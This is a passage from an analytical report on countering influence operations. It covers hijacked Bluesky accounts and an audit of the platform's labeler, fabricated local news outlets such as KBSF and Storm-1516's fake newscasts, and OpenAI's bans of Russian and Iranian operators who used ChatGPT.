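Bluesky also said that it removed most of the accounts within hours of their first post and that the posts averaged about 50 views. Outsiders can partly check the first claim because Bluesky publishes a public log of its labels, including those that mark takedowns. A researcher who kept a list of suspect accounts could look up when the company acted on them. But takedown labels give no specific reason, so the log does not show which removals concerned influence operations.

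Singh and colleagues used the log to study labels on posts from 2025. Half of the takedown labels came within 8.5 hours of the post. That is consistent with Bluesky's claim, but the figure covers removals of every kind. Zoé D. found that the Pravda network's bridged accounts typically stayed on Bluesky for weeks before they disappeared. Bluesky's claim concerns most accounts, so a minority that lasted longer would not disprove it.

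The figure of 50 views is harder to check because a view, unlike a like or a reply, leaves no public record. An average can also hide an occasional success: if 99 posts get 10 views each and one gets 4,010, the average is 50. The figure also leaves out any accounts that Bluesky has missed. *Tapping into America’s Distaste for Forever Wars*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes 19 core accounts that spread Iranian narratives and were deeply embedded in 15 Bluesky communities. Spreading these narratives does not prove that a state runs the accounts, but such well-connected accounts probably reach more than 50 people.

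### Hijacked accounts

In April 2026, a video made to look like a news report appeared on the Bluesky account of Ben Gilbert, a professor at the Colorado School of Mines. It blamed France's support for Ukraine for a shortage of police officers in France. Gilbert had not posted it. According to The Star's *Bluesky says Kremlin is hacking its platform to spread propaganda* (2026), a republished New York Times report, hijackers had taken over hundreds of accounts. The victims included journalists, professors, a Texas pollster and an anime artist. A Hollywood filmmaker's account carried an AI-altered video in which a Canadian police official seemed to criticize President Macron.

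Researchers at Clemson University attributed the campaign to the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under US, EU and British sanctions, and to the Matryoshka operation that had impersonated people on Bluesky a year earlier. The agency did not respond to a request for comment.

#### Why the usual checks fail

A stolen account has already passed any checks on new accounts, such as a phone code or a moderator's approval, because its real owner opened it. It also has a believable history and real followers.

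Bluesky introduced verification badges in 2025 and had given them to 4,327 accounts by the end of the year. Twenty-one outside organizations can also grant them, so a newspaper can vouch for its reporters. Badges help against the impersonation seen in 2025, since a reader can see that a supposed professor has none. They do not help against hijacking, because the hijacker posts under the account owner's badge.

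Bluesky said that nobody had broken into its systems and that the hijackers had probably used passwords leaked from other services. Many people use one password on several sites, so an attacker can try leaked email addresses and passwords on Bluesky until some work, at almost no cost per attempt.

Bluesky also said most of the hijacked accounts were old and dormant. Press coverage focused on journalists and academics, who were easier for reporters to find and more likely to speak publicly. Dormant accounts are useful to hijackers because their owners are not there to notice a strange post, and Bluesky has many of them. It had about 42 million users in May 2026, but only about 10.7 million were active each month in the second quarter, according to the Similarweb estimate in Slashdot's *Bluesky's Active User Base Shrinks 52% Over 18 Months*. If both figures are right, about three quarters of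 accounts were idle in a given month.

#### Who noticed, and how owners got back in

Several groups found the hijacked accounts. The volunteer collective dTeam, which tracks Russian operations, worked with Clemson University, and one monitor compiled a database of victims. Darren Linvill of Clemson said he had personally tracked "a couple of hundred" hijacked accounts and thought the real number was far higher. Bluesky also tracked the activity and removed as many as a couple of thousand posts.

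Bluesky suspended some accounts until their owners reset them. On 28 April, it suspended the account of Pamela Wood, a political reporter at The Baltimore Banner. The account had posted a video claiming that the New York Post had linked Ukraine to a man charged with trying to assassinate Trump. Wood was on vacation and had not opened the app for days, and Bluesky told her little more than that someone might have hacked the account. Jake Tucker, an editorial director in the games industry, wrote that he got his banned account back "somehow".

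Bluesky missed some of the posts. Gilbert learned about his from The New York Times and deleted it himself, so the video apparently stayed up until a reporter wrote to him.

Suspending a stolen account stops the hijacker at once, but it also silences the real owner until they prove who they are. A platform can delete everything from a fake account, but with a stolen one it has to remove the false posts, keep the real ones and return the account to its owner. Bluesky can do all of this for accounts on its own servers because those servers check the passwords. If someone hijacked an account on an independent server, Bluesky could hide the posts in its app, but only the server's operator could lock the hijacker out.

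The company advised users to choose a unique password and turn on two-factor authentication, which asks for a second code at login. Dormant users are the least likely to follow this advice. Requiring a second step from anyone who returns after a long absence would protect them anyway, but it would lock out people who had lost access to their old email address.

#### What the hijackers may have wanted

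Matryoshka specializes in fake reports with the logos of real news organizations, and it seems to want fact-checkers to debunk them, which spreads the claims further. Russian outlets also cite the posts as if they came from the West. A post with 50 views can work well for this, especially if it comes from the account of a real American professor. Joseph Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that tracks disinformation, cautioned, "Sophistication isn't impact," and said the operation depends more on public perception than on persuading anyone.

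Linvill pointed out that such an operation needs to get lucky only a couple of times. Millions of people saw videos from an earlier Matryoshka campaign that claimed the US foreign aid agency had paid celebrities to visit Ukraine. A low average on Bluesky is a good sign about the platform's defenses, but it does not measure how far a false claim spreads once other outlets pick it up.

### What an outside audit found

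Singh and colleagues audited Bluesky's own labeler, which is on by default for every user. Their sample covered 10.7 million labels on posts from 2025. They could not see how Bluesky made each decision, so they measured the delay between a post and its label. A label that arrives within seconds almost certainly comes from software, while one that takes days probably involves a person.

| Label | Median delay |
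|---|---|
| Spam | 1.7 seconds |
| Explicit sexual images | 5.5 seconds |
| Self-harm | 10.2 seconds |
| Rude | 8.4 days |
| Threat | 10.8 days |
| Intolerant | 13.0 days |

Bluesky's own report supports this interpretation. It says software applied 95% of all labels, but people applied every label for rudeness, threats and intolerance. In Chou and colleagues' study, more than 80% of posts with those three labels received them at least a day late.

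The spam labels matter most for automated deception. The sample contained 78,077 of them, 99% on replies, and 95% arrived within about 12 seconds. Replies let a spammer with a new account and no followers reach readers under somebody else's popular post. Software that acts in two seconds can hide such a reply before many people see it. Bluesky does less about false popularity, since all the bought engagement in the NATO StratCom COE test stayed visible there.

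#### How much the labeler misses

The researchers checked 1,000 labeled posts by hand and agreed that 83.7% were harmful. They agreed with 90% of the labels that software had applied, but only 51% of those for rudeness. Most of the "rude" posts were replies, which the researchers read without the surrounding conversation, so missing context may explain some of the disagreement.

They then judged 1,000 random posts and found 27 that were harmful. Bluesky had labeled six of them, or 22%, but the sample is so small that the true share could plausibly be between about 11% and 41%. Bluesky had labeled six of the ten posts in categories that software handles and none of the 17 in categories that people handle. Moderators mostly see what users report, so an unreported post usually stays unlabeled.

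The software also misses some harmful images. A commercial service scores each image on many features, and Bluesky's rules turn some of those scores into labels. For example, an image gets the self-harm label if its self-harm score is at least 0.96. The researchers looked for unlabeled images that resembled labeled ones and found 36 harmful posts that the system had missed. In 22 of them the score was below a threshold, and in the other 14 Bluesky had no rule for the feature that stood out. Bluesky published a version of these rules in 2024, so an attacker could test an image against them before posting it, though the company may have changed them since.

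Neither test measures how well Bluesky catches influence operations. The hand-checked sample of labeled posts left out spam, and none of the 13 labels in the audit marks a claim as false. A politely worded fake news video doesn't break rules against rudeness, threats or nudity, so Bluesky has to catch it by recognizing the accounts that post it. Its investigators do that out of public view.

Even so, the researchers could do the audit without the company's permission, because the posts and the labels are public. They could also compare their results with Bluesky's own report. Nobody outside X could audit the 13,000 accounts it suspended before the 2026 midterms in this way.

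### Accounts on other people's servers

Bluesky can hide any account in its own app, no matter who hosts it. But the posts stay on the original server, and another app can still show them. Likewise, the Pravda network's Mastodon accounts kept posting after their copies vanished from Bluesky. New batches of bridged accounts arrived each month, so removals on Bluesky did not reduce the supply. Zoé D. asked Bluesky whether it had removed the missing accounts but received no answer.

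IFTAS reported that in November 2026 the Pravda network also began opening accounts on small AT Protocol servers. Hiding these accounts in Bluesky's app protects nearly all human readers, since nearly everyone uses that app. It does much less against an operation that wants AI companies to collect its posts, because those companies' software can read the servers or the public stream directly.

Bluesky's protection works so well for readers because the network is less distributed in practice than its design allows. As other apps gain users, each decision by Bluesky, including those that governments demand, will cover a smaller share of the audience. Bluesky runs special labelers for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil, and users who connect from those countries cannot switch them off. Another organization's app would not have to apply these labels. By the time of the audit, only three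 of the five labelers had issued any labels, 115 in all.

### Whether independent labelers are a real backup

Anyone may run a labeler, and users can subscribe to several alongside the official one, as *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) explains. An independent labeler can flag an operation that Bluesky has missed or chosen to ignore. heise online's *Russian disinformation campaigns discover Bluesky* describes a labeler that flagged early pro-Russian campaigns on Bluesky. Its operators did not need Bluesky's approval, whereas Meta's fact-checking partners could no longer label content in the United States when Meta ended its fact-checking program there.

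The main limit of independent labelers is their reach. Suppose Bluesky misses a network of fake accounts, an independent labeler catches every one of them, and 2% of users subscribe to that labeler. The other 98% still see the posts without a warning. An independent labeler also cannot see login data or suspend an account, so it can find coordinated posts but cannot return a hijacked account to its owner. If Bluesky's relay or App View fails, most subscribers lose the labeler's warnings along with the rest of the service.

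Running a labeler is becoming cheaper. Chou and colleagues tested AI models that anyone can download, including three small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. On posts where the human judges agreed, these models caught 81% to 97% of those that broke Bluesky's rules on rudeness, intolerance or threats, and passed 91% to 100% of the harmless ones.

Errors on harmless posts add up, however, because most posts are harmless. In Singh's random sample, 17 posts in 1,000 fell into categories that people handle. A model that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would produce about 15 correct labels and 49 wrong ones. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest, it would produce about 10 wrong ones. A volunteer would still have to review the results. A model that judges one post at a time would also not detect that forty accounts had published the same video.

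A labeler becomes a much stronger backup when another app turns it on by default. In 2025, the newsletter *Bluesky Report* described plans for an app from Blacksky, a community project that builds its own services on the AT Protocol, with Blacksky's labeler on from the start. The app's users would have a second moderator without having to look for one. But if Bluesky and Blacksky relied on the same commercial image scanner or AI model, they could still miss the same posts.

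Independent services would matter most if Bluesky itself became the problem. *The Astrosky Ecosystem* (2026), a paper about a science network on the same protocol, argues that users could then move their data to new servers and continue in a copy of the app. Doing this at scale would require a copy of the network's public data. In March 2026, *Introducing Hubble* (fig, 2026) announced a project to build one, with a grant from Bluesky. A copy would preserve the posts, but whoever took over would also need people to moderate them around the clock, as Bluesky's staff do now.

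## Local news: invented outlets and shrinking newsrooms

Local news became distributed without anyone planning it. Each town's newspaper or television station hired its own reporters, its own editor decided what to publish, and nobody could order thousands of editors to run the same story. Readers could also check the reporting more easily than a platform's users can, because they could attend the same council meeting or walk past the burned-out house. Perhaps for that reason, Americans trust local news more than national news. In a Pew Research Center survey from October 2025, 70% of adults had at least some trust in information from local news organizations, compared with 56% for national ones.

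An impostor can exploit some of that trust without breaking into a newsroom. Local outlets have predictable names, such as a city followed by "Times" or four call letters for a television station, and a reader from elsewhere rarely knows which combinations exist. Anyone can register a web address containing plausible call letters. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American stations, keeps a public register of them. That register is the kind of central identity authority Douceur said a network of strangers needs, but web browsers and social media platforms don't consult it.

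### A television station that did not exist

On 2 September 2024, a website calling itself KBSF San Francisco News published a story claiming that Kamala Harris, then the US vice president and Democratic presidential candidate, had hit a 13-year-old girl with her car in June 2011 and driven away. In a video, a woman identified as Alicia Brown said she was that girl and that two men had frightened her mother into silence. The site was a WordPress blog set up thirteen days earlier, according to CBS News' *Sham U.S. news site spreads false claims about Kamala Harris*.

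Hardly anyone seems to have noticed the story for more than a day. Czopek and Tuquero (2024) traced its spread for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *No proof Kamala Harris injured a person in 2011 car crash*. The earliest post they found on X, by a self-described conspiracy theorist, appeared before 11 a.m. on 3 September. Minutes later, an account in a network of pro-Trump meme makers shared the article and then the video, which drew more than 700,000 views. A third account shared the video within two hours and drew more than 1.8 million views. CBS News counted more than 7 million views on X for posts with the article or the video.

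The website was offline by midday on 4 September, but by then people were sharing the video without it. BBC's *Baseless claim about Harris crash spread by mysterious website* (2024) reports that similar sites typically appear shortly before a fabricated story, surround it with dozens of articles taken from real outlets, and go offline once it has spread.

#### How reporters disproved it

The Polish Press Agency could annul the false dispatch that hackers put on its wire, but the KBSF story came from an invented outlet, so no real newsroom could retract it. Reporters had to disprove it piece by piece, using records that other people had kept for other reasons. The FCC's register did not list KBSF. The San Francisco police searched for emergency calls and crash reports near the street corner named in the video and found none. A photograph of a smashed windshield came from a 2018 accident in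 Guam, which the island's Pacific Daily News had covered at the time. Both X-rays came from medical journals, and one showed the ribs of a 58-year-old patient in China.

PolitiFact published its findings on 5 September, two days after the video began to spread widely. VERIFY, a fact-checking team that supplies a group of real local stations, obtained its own statement from the police. Stations in Texas and Ohio helped spread the correction by running VERIFY's text on their websites.

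The platforms did less. TikTok told CBS News it had removed the video, and X sent an automatic reply. Meta pointed to its third-party fact-checking program. Four months later, it announced that it would end the program in the United States.

#### Who made it

On 17 September, Microsoft's *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts* (2024) attributed the video to a Russian operation it called Storm-1516. US intelligence officials also blamed Russian actors a week later, according to McClatchy's *U.S. intelligence says Russians created fake California news site* (2024). Microsoft's report doesn't include the technical evidence for its conclusion, so the public has to trust the company and the agencies. Their agreement makes the attribution fairly strong, though they may have drawn on some of the same evidence.

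A NewsGuard researcher thought KBSF resembled a network of more than 160 fake news sites connected to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who lives in Russia. Dougan told the BBC that KBSF was not his.

The attackers probably didn't use generative AI to make the video. Hany Farid, a professor who specializes in manipulated media, tested the woman's face and voice, found no sign of it, and concluded that somebody had staged the interview. The attackers therefore needed only an actor, a few stolen pictures and a web address.

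### The same operation in the 2026 midterms

Storm-1516 remained active after the 2024 election. YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026), an unsigned article on a campaigning website, summarizes several governments' findings. VIGINUM, the French agency that also investigated the Pravda network, counted 77 Storm-1516 operations between August 2023 and March 2025. Of these, 35 targeted Ukraine's leaders and about 20 concerned elections in Europe and the United States.

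According to VIGINUM, a throwaway account or a paid stranger posing as a witness first posts the fabrication. Websites that look like news outlets then report it, and finally Russian state media, embassies and other networks push it to a wider audience. Fortune (2024) reported that some researchers called the whole operation CopyCop. Others now use that name only for Dougan's websites, which publish many of Storm-1516's videos.

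The number of fake news sites has kept growing. In December 2024, the US Treasury said that Russian military intelligence had paid a Moscow think tank to run an AI server and more than 100 fake news sites. The security company Recorded Future reported in September 2025 that CopyCop had added at least 200 sites since March, and that its operators wrote the articles with their own copies of Meta's Llama 3 models.

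In the last two weeks before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Storm-1516 released fabricated videos accusing three Democratic Senate candidates of sexual assault or violence. In Ohio and Maine, the makers no longer invented a station. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) shows that they based the Ohio video, which attacked Sherrod Brown, on a real newscast about a different politician that Cleveland's Channel 19 had put online on 21 October. They kept the opening footage of the anchor and replaced the sound with an AI-generated voice. They also left the original time and temperature in the corner of the screen, so anybody who found the real broadcast could see where the footage came from.

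That match is better evidence than the result from an AI detector Lead Stories also used. The detector rated a nine-second clip 88.4% likely to contain AI-generated speech, but that score is hard to interpret without knowing how often the detector flags real newscasts.

Researchers reacted faster than in 2024, when fifteen days passed between the KBSF story's publication and Microsoft's report. An account posted the Ohio video at 6:58 p.m. UTC on 26 October, and the Gnida Project, an anonymous research group, attributed it to Storm-1516 that day. NewsGuard followed a day later.

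But the evidence was again circumstantial. NewsGuard relied on the video's format and how accounts spread it. Darren Linvill of Clemson University found that accounts sharing the new videos had shared earlier Storm-1516 material, according to *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an AP report republished by MPR News. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency publicly identified some Russian fakes in past elections but did not answer the AP's questions this time.

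#### Inventing a station or impersonating one

An invented station lacks both the reputation of a real one and the staff who could deny a false story. On 28 October, an account on X posted a fake video report attributed to WABI, a station in Bangor, Maine, claiming that the Senate candidate Troy Jackson had threatened his staff with an axe. The next day, WABI's general manager told Lead Stories that the station had not produced or aired the video and had asked X to remove it. Like the editors in Warsaw, WABI's staff knew at once that the report was not theirs.

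Using real people carries the same risk for the attacker, because they can deny the story. Reporters found no sign that "Alicia Brown" existed, so there was probably no one to deny having been in a crash. The Ohio video used the name and photograph of a woman who had once interned for Sherrod Brown, and she told the AP that the claims attributed to her were "completely made up".

WABI could deny the report but had no way to stop it from circulating. X took down the first posts of the Ohio video and of one about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, and suspended the accounts that posted them. The AP still found copies the next day, some with hundreds of shares. Most people who see such a clip on X probably live outside the station's area, so they would miss a denial on its evening news. Lead Stories had a better chance of reaching them because it had joined the AP and five other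 newsrooms in a shared effort to track election falsehoods, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

### How many imitations, and how many newspapers

Americans run many of the imitation local news outlets in the United States. Journalists call these outlets "pink slime", after a meat by-product that processors add to beef to make it look better. The New York Sun's *Democrats Fire Up ‘Fake News’ Websites to Sway Battleground State Voters* reports that one company, Metric Media, set up as many as 1,200 imitation local outlets before the 2020 election to promote conservative candidates. Metric Media's network also sells services including Facebook advertising, automated phone calls and printed newspapers, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

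Democrats have copied the method. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) found at least 51 sites with names such as the Milwaukee Metro Times, built on a similar template. They surrounded slanted political articles with items about local sports teams and attractions. The BBC found the same camouflage on the Russian-linked sites, although much of the material on American sites is real news with a hidden sponsor rather than pure invention. NPR (2022) reviewed printed papers from a Republican operative's network in Illinois and found no clear statement of their political purpose.

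Counts of these outlets depend heavily on definitions. NewsGuard reported 1,265 pink slime sites in June 2024, and *Phony 'news' portals surpass US newspaper sites, researchers say* (2024) reported that they outnumbered the sites of American newspapers. That comparison used only the 1,213 daily papers that Northwestern University's Medill journalism school counted in 2023. Medill also counted 4,792 weeklies that year, and with those included, newspapers outnumbered pink slime sites by nearly five to one.

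| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Politically motivated sites that pose as independent local news outlets | 1,265 (June 2024) |
| NewsGuard | News sites with mostly AI-written articles, little human oversight and no clear disclosure | 2,089 (October 2025) |
| Medill | Daily newspapers | 1,033 (2024) |
| Medill | Weekly newspapers | 4,562 (2024) |
| Medill | Counties with no locally based news source | 213 (2025) |

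The AI-written sites are a different group from the pink slime sites, though the two overlap. CBS News described them in 2024 as publishing whatever was trending on Google, which suggests that most want advertising money. NewsGuard had found just over 1,000 by then, so its list roughly doubled in about a year. Some of that growth may reflect better searching.

Local newspapers are disappearing as invented outlets multiply. More than 130 papers closed in the year before Medill's 2025 report, and almost 40% of those that existed in 2005 have gone. Medill counts dailies and weeklies that carry local news, but not free advertising sheets or specialist titles. The two trends differ in speed because a person can copy a template in an afternoon, but building a newspaper takes reporters and years of work.

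### Few people visit the sites

*The Consumption of Pink Slime Journalism* (Moore, Dahlke and colleagues, 2023) estimates from web browsing records that 3.7% of American adults, roughly 9.5 million people, visited at least one pink slime site around the 2020 US election. This is far fewer than the number of sites might suggest, and a visit may last only seconds.

Visits probably understate how many people saw the stories, though. Hardly anyone needed to visit KBSF's website to see its video, which collected millions of views, and a browsing study would have recorded those viewers as X users. Storm-1516 uses the site mainly to make a video look as if a newsroom had checked it. Clint Watts, who ran Microsoft's threat analysis center, told Fortune that as an election approaches people take in information from sources they "wouldn't even know to evaluate".

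A few large companies therefore determine much of a fake local outlet's reach. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), an NPR report, describes sites of unknown origin that targeted key House races in the 2026 midterms. ChatGPT picked up the sites in its answers, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

### Are many newsrooms hard to capture at once?

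Independent newsrooms should be hard to capture all at once, because an attacker who wants a false story in a thousand local papers has to get past a thousand editors. Storm-1516's record loosely fits this argument. Its operators built or imitated outlets, which suggests that they found this easier than getting real ones to publish their stories. No study has measured how often real local newsrooms accept a planted story, so the comparison rests on the attackers' choices.

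An attacker may also need only one newsroom. Suppose that each of 200 independent outlets has a 1% chance of running a particular false story. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87,

or 87%. If the attacker wants a link with a real newspaper's name on it to post on X, a large number of newsrooms makes the task easier. The independence of the other 199 limits how many readers see the story in their own paper, but it has no effect on how far the link travels.

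Local newsrooms are also less independent than one would expect from their number. An owner can impose the same words on many of them, as Sinclair Broadcast Group did in 2018 when it had anchors at dozens of stations read one script warning viewers about fake stories. A failure in a shared system can also affect many newsrooms at once. In February 2025, a cyberattack on Lee Enterprises disrupted dozens of its newspapers. The attack did not plant anything in them, but an intruder with access to a chain's publishing system might be able to plant false stories.

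Newspapers with separate owners can still publish the same errors if they buy the same material. In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer both carried a summer supplement from King Features, a company that sells ready-made content to newspapers. A freelancer had used AI to draft its list of recommended books, and ten of the fifteen titles did not exist. A false claim about a candidate, which would do more harm, could have reached readers in both cities the same way. Smaller newsrooms have more reason to buy such material because they have fewer people to write their own, and they also have fewer people to check it.

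Shared templates may create another weakness. WABI and Cleveland's Channel 19 both belong to Gray Media, which owns more than 100 stations. If a group's stations use similar graphics, a forger who can imitate one can imitate the rest with little extra work. There is no evidence that Storm-1516 picked those two stations for this reason.

Shared ownership and copy also help corrections spread, as when VERIFY's check of the KBSF story appeared on stations in two states. Attackers' sites can have shared weaknesses too. Researchers at Clemson and Recorded Future tied Dougan to his network partly through his IP address, and once they knew one site's features, they could look for others like it. An operator who built every site from scratch would be harder to trace but would lose the savings that make hundreds of sites affordable.

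### Are places without local news easier to deceive?

The evidence that fake outlets do best where real ones have closed is mostly indirect. Darr, Hitt and Dunaway (2018), in *Newspaper Closures Polarize Voting Behavior*, compared areas that had lost a newspaper with similar areas that had not. Split-ticket voting, or choosing different parties for different offices, fell by 1.9% where a paper had closed. The researchers think people replaced local news with national news, which is more partisan. That could make a fabricated scandal about a national politician more believable, but they did not test this. No study has directly compared how well places with and without a newsroom resist a planted story.

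Operators' choices do not support the assumption either. The 51 Democratic sites concentrated on swing states, and the sites that Huo investigated targeted key House races. Storm-1516 set its stories in San Francisco, Cleveland and Bangor, which all have working newsrooms. These operators seem to choose places for their political value. San Francisco residents, who would know the local channels, were also among the people least likely to believe in KBSF, so the name was more useful for convincing voters in other states.

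Losing local news probably matters more for disproving a false story than for believing it in the first place. Part of PolitiFact's case against the KBSF story was that no newspaper had reported such a crash in 2011. An empty archive is good evidence only if somebody would have reported the event. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a claim is true, and that a real event of that kind would have had a 90% chance of making the local paper. After a search finds nothing, the chance that the claim is true becomes

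(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 0.024,

or about 2%. In a county where no reporter was working, a real event might have had only a 10% chance of leaving a published trace. The same empty search then gives

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) = 0.18,

so the claim is almost as plausible as before. These are invented figures, but they show why a false story set in one of Medill's 213 counties could be much harder to refute than one set in San Francisco.

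The same gap affects the AI systems that write Community Notes, which often have nothing to cite until a reporter has looked into a rumor. The gap would also grow with time, because a paper that closes this year will have no 2027 coverage for fact-checkers to search when somebody invents a scandal from that year. Police and court records would survive, but officials rarely check them against a rumor unless somebody asks. San Francisco's police searched theirs after reporters had called.

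## AI companies: banning operators and resisting floods of planted text

An editor who receives a freelancer's article sees only the finished text. If the freelancer wrote it with a chatbot, the chatbot's company may also have the instructions, earlier drafts and cover letter. An AI company can therefore find people who use its models to deceive and cut them off. But its chatbot answers questions from a very large audience, so a falsehood in its answers could spread as widely as one on a news agency's wire.

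A chatbot draws on text from all over the web, so its sources are distributed. But one company does most of the checking and decides what users see, because it trains the model and chooses how the chatbot searches. Outsiders can test the chatbot by asking it questions, but they cannot see other people's conversations.

### A research center run from Russia

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned two groups of accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran. It called the Russian operation "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, an invented person whose name the operators used to run an organization called the Social Research Center.

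*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the center presented itself as a research platform on Indian communities in Latin America and India's relations with the region. The operators hired local researchers, paid their salaries and directed their work. The researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russians. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the center produced more than 60 articles, many of them original research. A detector of AI-written text would have been little use, because people wrote most of the articles.

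The operators used ChatGPT mainly for office work, such as translating documents and writing reports on their achievements for an unnamed superior. A small part of their activity was producing fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the fakes spread far enough that fact-checkers and officials had to deny them.

In one internal report, the operators claimed that in May 2026 they had posed as Lima's education authority and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led Ukrainian nationalists before and during the Second World War, and his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The Peruvian outlet Extra reported that one such event took place. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Polish news report about the event then led a far-right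 Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

OpenAI could not establish which organization ran the operation. The operators claimed credit for stories that others had already linked to Politology, a network that grew out of the businesses of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late oligarch behind the Internet Research Agency. One was an invented story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. But OpenAI found that the operators also claimed successes they had no part in, so their claims are weak evidence that they belonged to Politology.

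### Seven invented journalists

OpenAI called the Iranian operation "Bogus Bylines". Its operators wrote to ChatGPT mostly in Persian, using it to polish long articles about the war between the United States and Iran and to draft emails pitching them to editors. The articles appeared under seven invented names, most with biographies that placed the writer in the United States, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). OpenAI found almost 100 of the articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized online outlets, dated from July 2025 to October 2026, or about six a month.

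The outlets included the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can post without prior staff review. The British site Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the invented writers. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that AI had helped the operators produce language that felt authentic, which an Iranian operation would have struggled to do a few years earlier.

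Editors could easily have checked one of these writers. "Ervin B. Hoskins" described himself as an American freelancer, but X's public information about his account showed that it connected through an Android app in West Asia, and Instagram's placed his account there in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Another of the names, "Michael Harrison", had already come up in March 2026, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign, but the operation was still placing articles seven months later.

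The operators also generated batches of comments in English and Persian for social media. The comments drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI thought the operation looked like the work of a company running campaigns for hire, but it could not identify the company.

### How far the operations reached

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020 before he joined the company as an investigator. The scale runs from 1, for material that stays in one community on one platform, to 6, for material that prompts a policy response or a call to violence. The table below gives OpenAI's ratings for the two operations and for a smaller Russian one that the company exposed in August 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) summarizes the first two.

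| Activity | How far it got | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian comments on social media | Little engagement | 2 |
| Fake Israeli think tank run from Russia | Several platforms, some real followers | Low end of 3 |
| Iranian articles under false names | About a dozen online outlets | 4 |
| Dark Clark | Public response from a politician | 5 |

Dark Clark was the first category 5 operation that OpenAI had disrupted. But the scale measures the kinds of places a story reaches, not how many people see or believe it. Dark Clark got its high rating because one politician reacted to a news report, and the same story could have received that rating with a few thousand readers. OpenAI can confirm that the articles appeared, but the claim that Russians wrote to the schools relies on reports by people who had reason to exaggerate.

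It is also unknown how many people read the planted Iranian articles, though one of the outlets had almost 2 million Facebook followers.

OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. It found that operations that got into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts, so about six articles a month placed with editors can matter more than thousands of comments. The finding fits the low view counts that Bluesky reported for covert accounts.

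### What OpenAI could see, and who can check it

X and Instagram could see where Hoskins logged in from. OpenAI could see the same group of users polishing articles for all seven writers, drafting the emails to editors and reporting on the results. The Social Research Center would have been even harder for a social media company to catch, because it had real employees who did real research. OpenAI found users in Russia writing to a superior about how they ran the center. Linvill said the operators had wanted a shortcut, and that it helped get them caught.

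Even a marginal use of AI can lead investigators to a larger operation. In August 2026, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation built around the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel. The investigation had started with AI-generated social media posts that promoted the institute. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) explains that the company's models had not written the institute's articles. Of the 36 articles that investigators checked, 34 were copies of other people's work, some under the wrong author's name. One article on the site called Germany's former "traffic-light" government "the Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light.

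Most of what an operator asks a chatbot to do looks harmless on its own. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a gray zone of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or part of an abuse. At an OpenAI event, Nimmo and his colleague Albert Zhang said they look for deceptive behavior and hidden coordination, and use the company's own AI agents to search for suspicious patterns. The access that let OpenAI expose the Russian reports also covers the drafts of ordinary journalists and campaigners, who have to trust the company to use it only against deceivers.

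OpenAI reported these findings itself. Journalists could confirm some of them, since the Iranian articles and the news of the school event were public. Nobody outside the company can check how it linked the accounts or how many operations it missed. Its detection rate therefore can't be estimated from the thirty exposures alone, just as X's can't be estimated from its removal counts.

The company can also have a stake in the subject it reports on. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) exposed two groups of accounts, probably from China. One of them used ChatGPT to write comments blaming data centers for higher electricity bills. OpenAI depends on data centers, so it benefits if the public associates that complaint with China. That is a good reason to want an outside auditor, though it doesn't make the report wrong, and Nimmo and Zhang stressed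 that they were not trying to suppress legitimate debate.

### What a ban achieves

OpenAI banned the accounts, published its findings and shared information with the authorities. It could not withdraw the articles the way the Polish Press Agency annulled its false dispatches, so each outlet had to decide for itself what to do. Middle East Monitor took down the invented writers' author pages, while the posts on Daily Kos were still up when NPR published its report.

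A banned operator can switch to another company's model. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that returned after OpenAI exposed it in October 2024. When it returned, its operators were also trying to make videos with other companies' AI tools. Some groups use several companies' models from the start. Lautman reports that in July 2026 the research group INPACT found invoices showing that Politology had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude.

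An operator can also download a model and run it privately, where no company can read the requests or close the account. The loss in quality is small. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Even much older models are good enough for most propaganda, as shown by DC Weekly's use of GPT-3 and the CopyCop sites' use of Llama 3.

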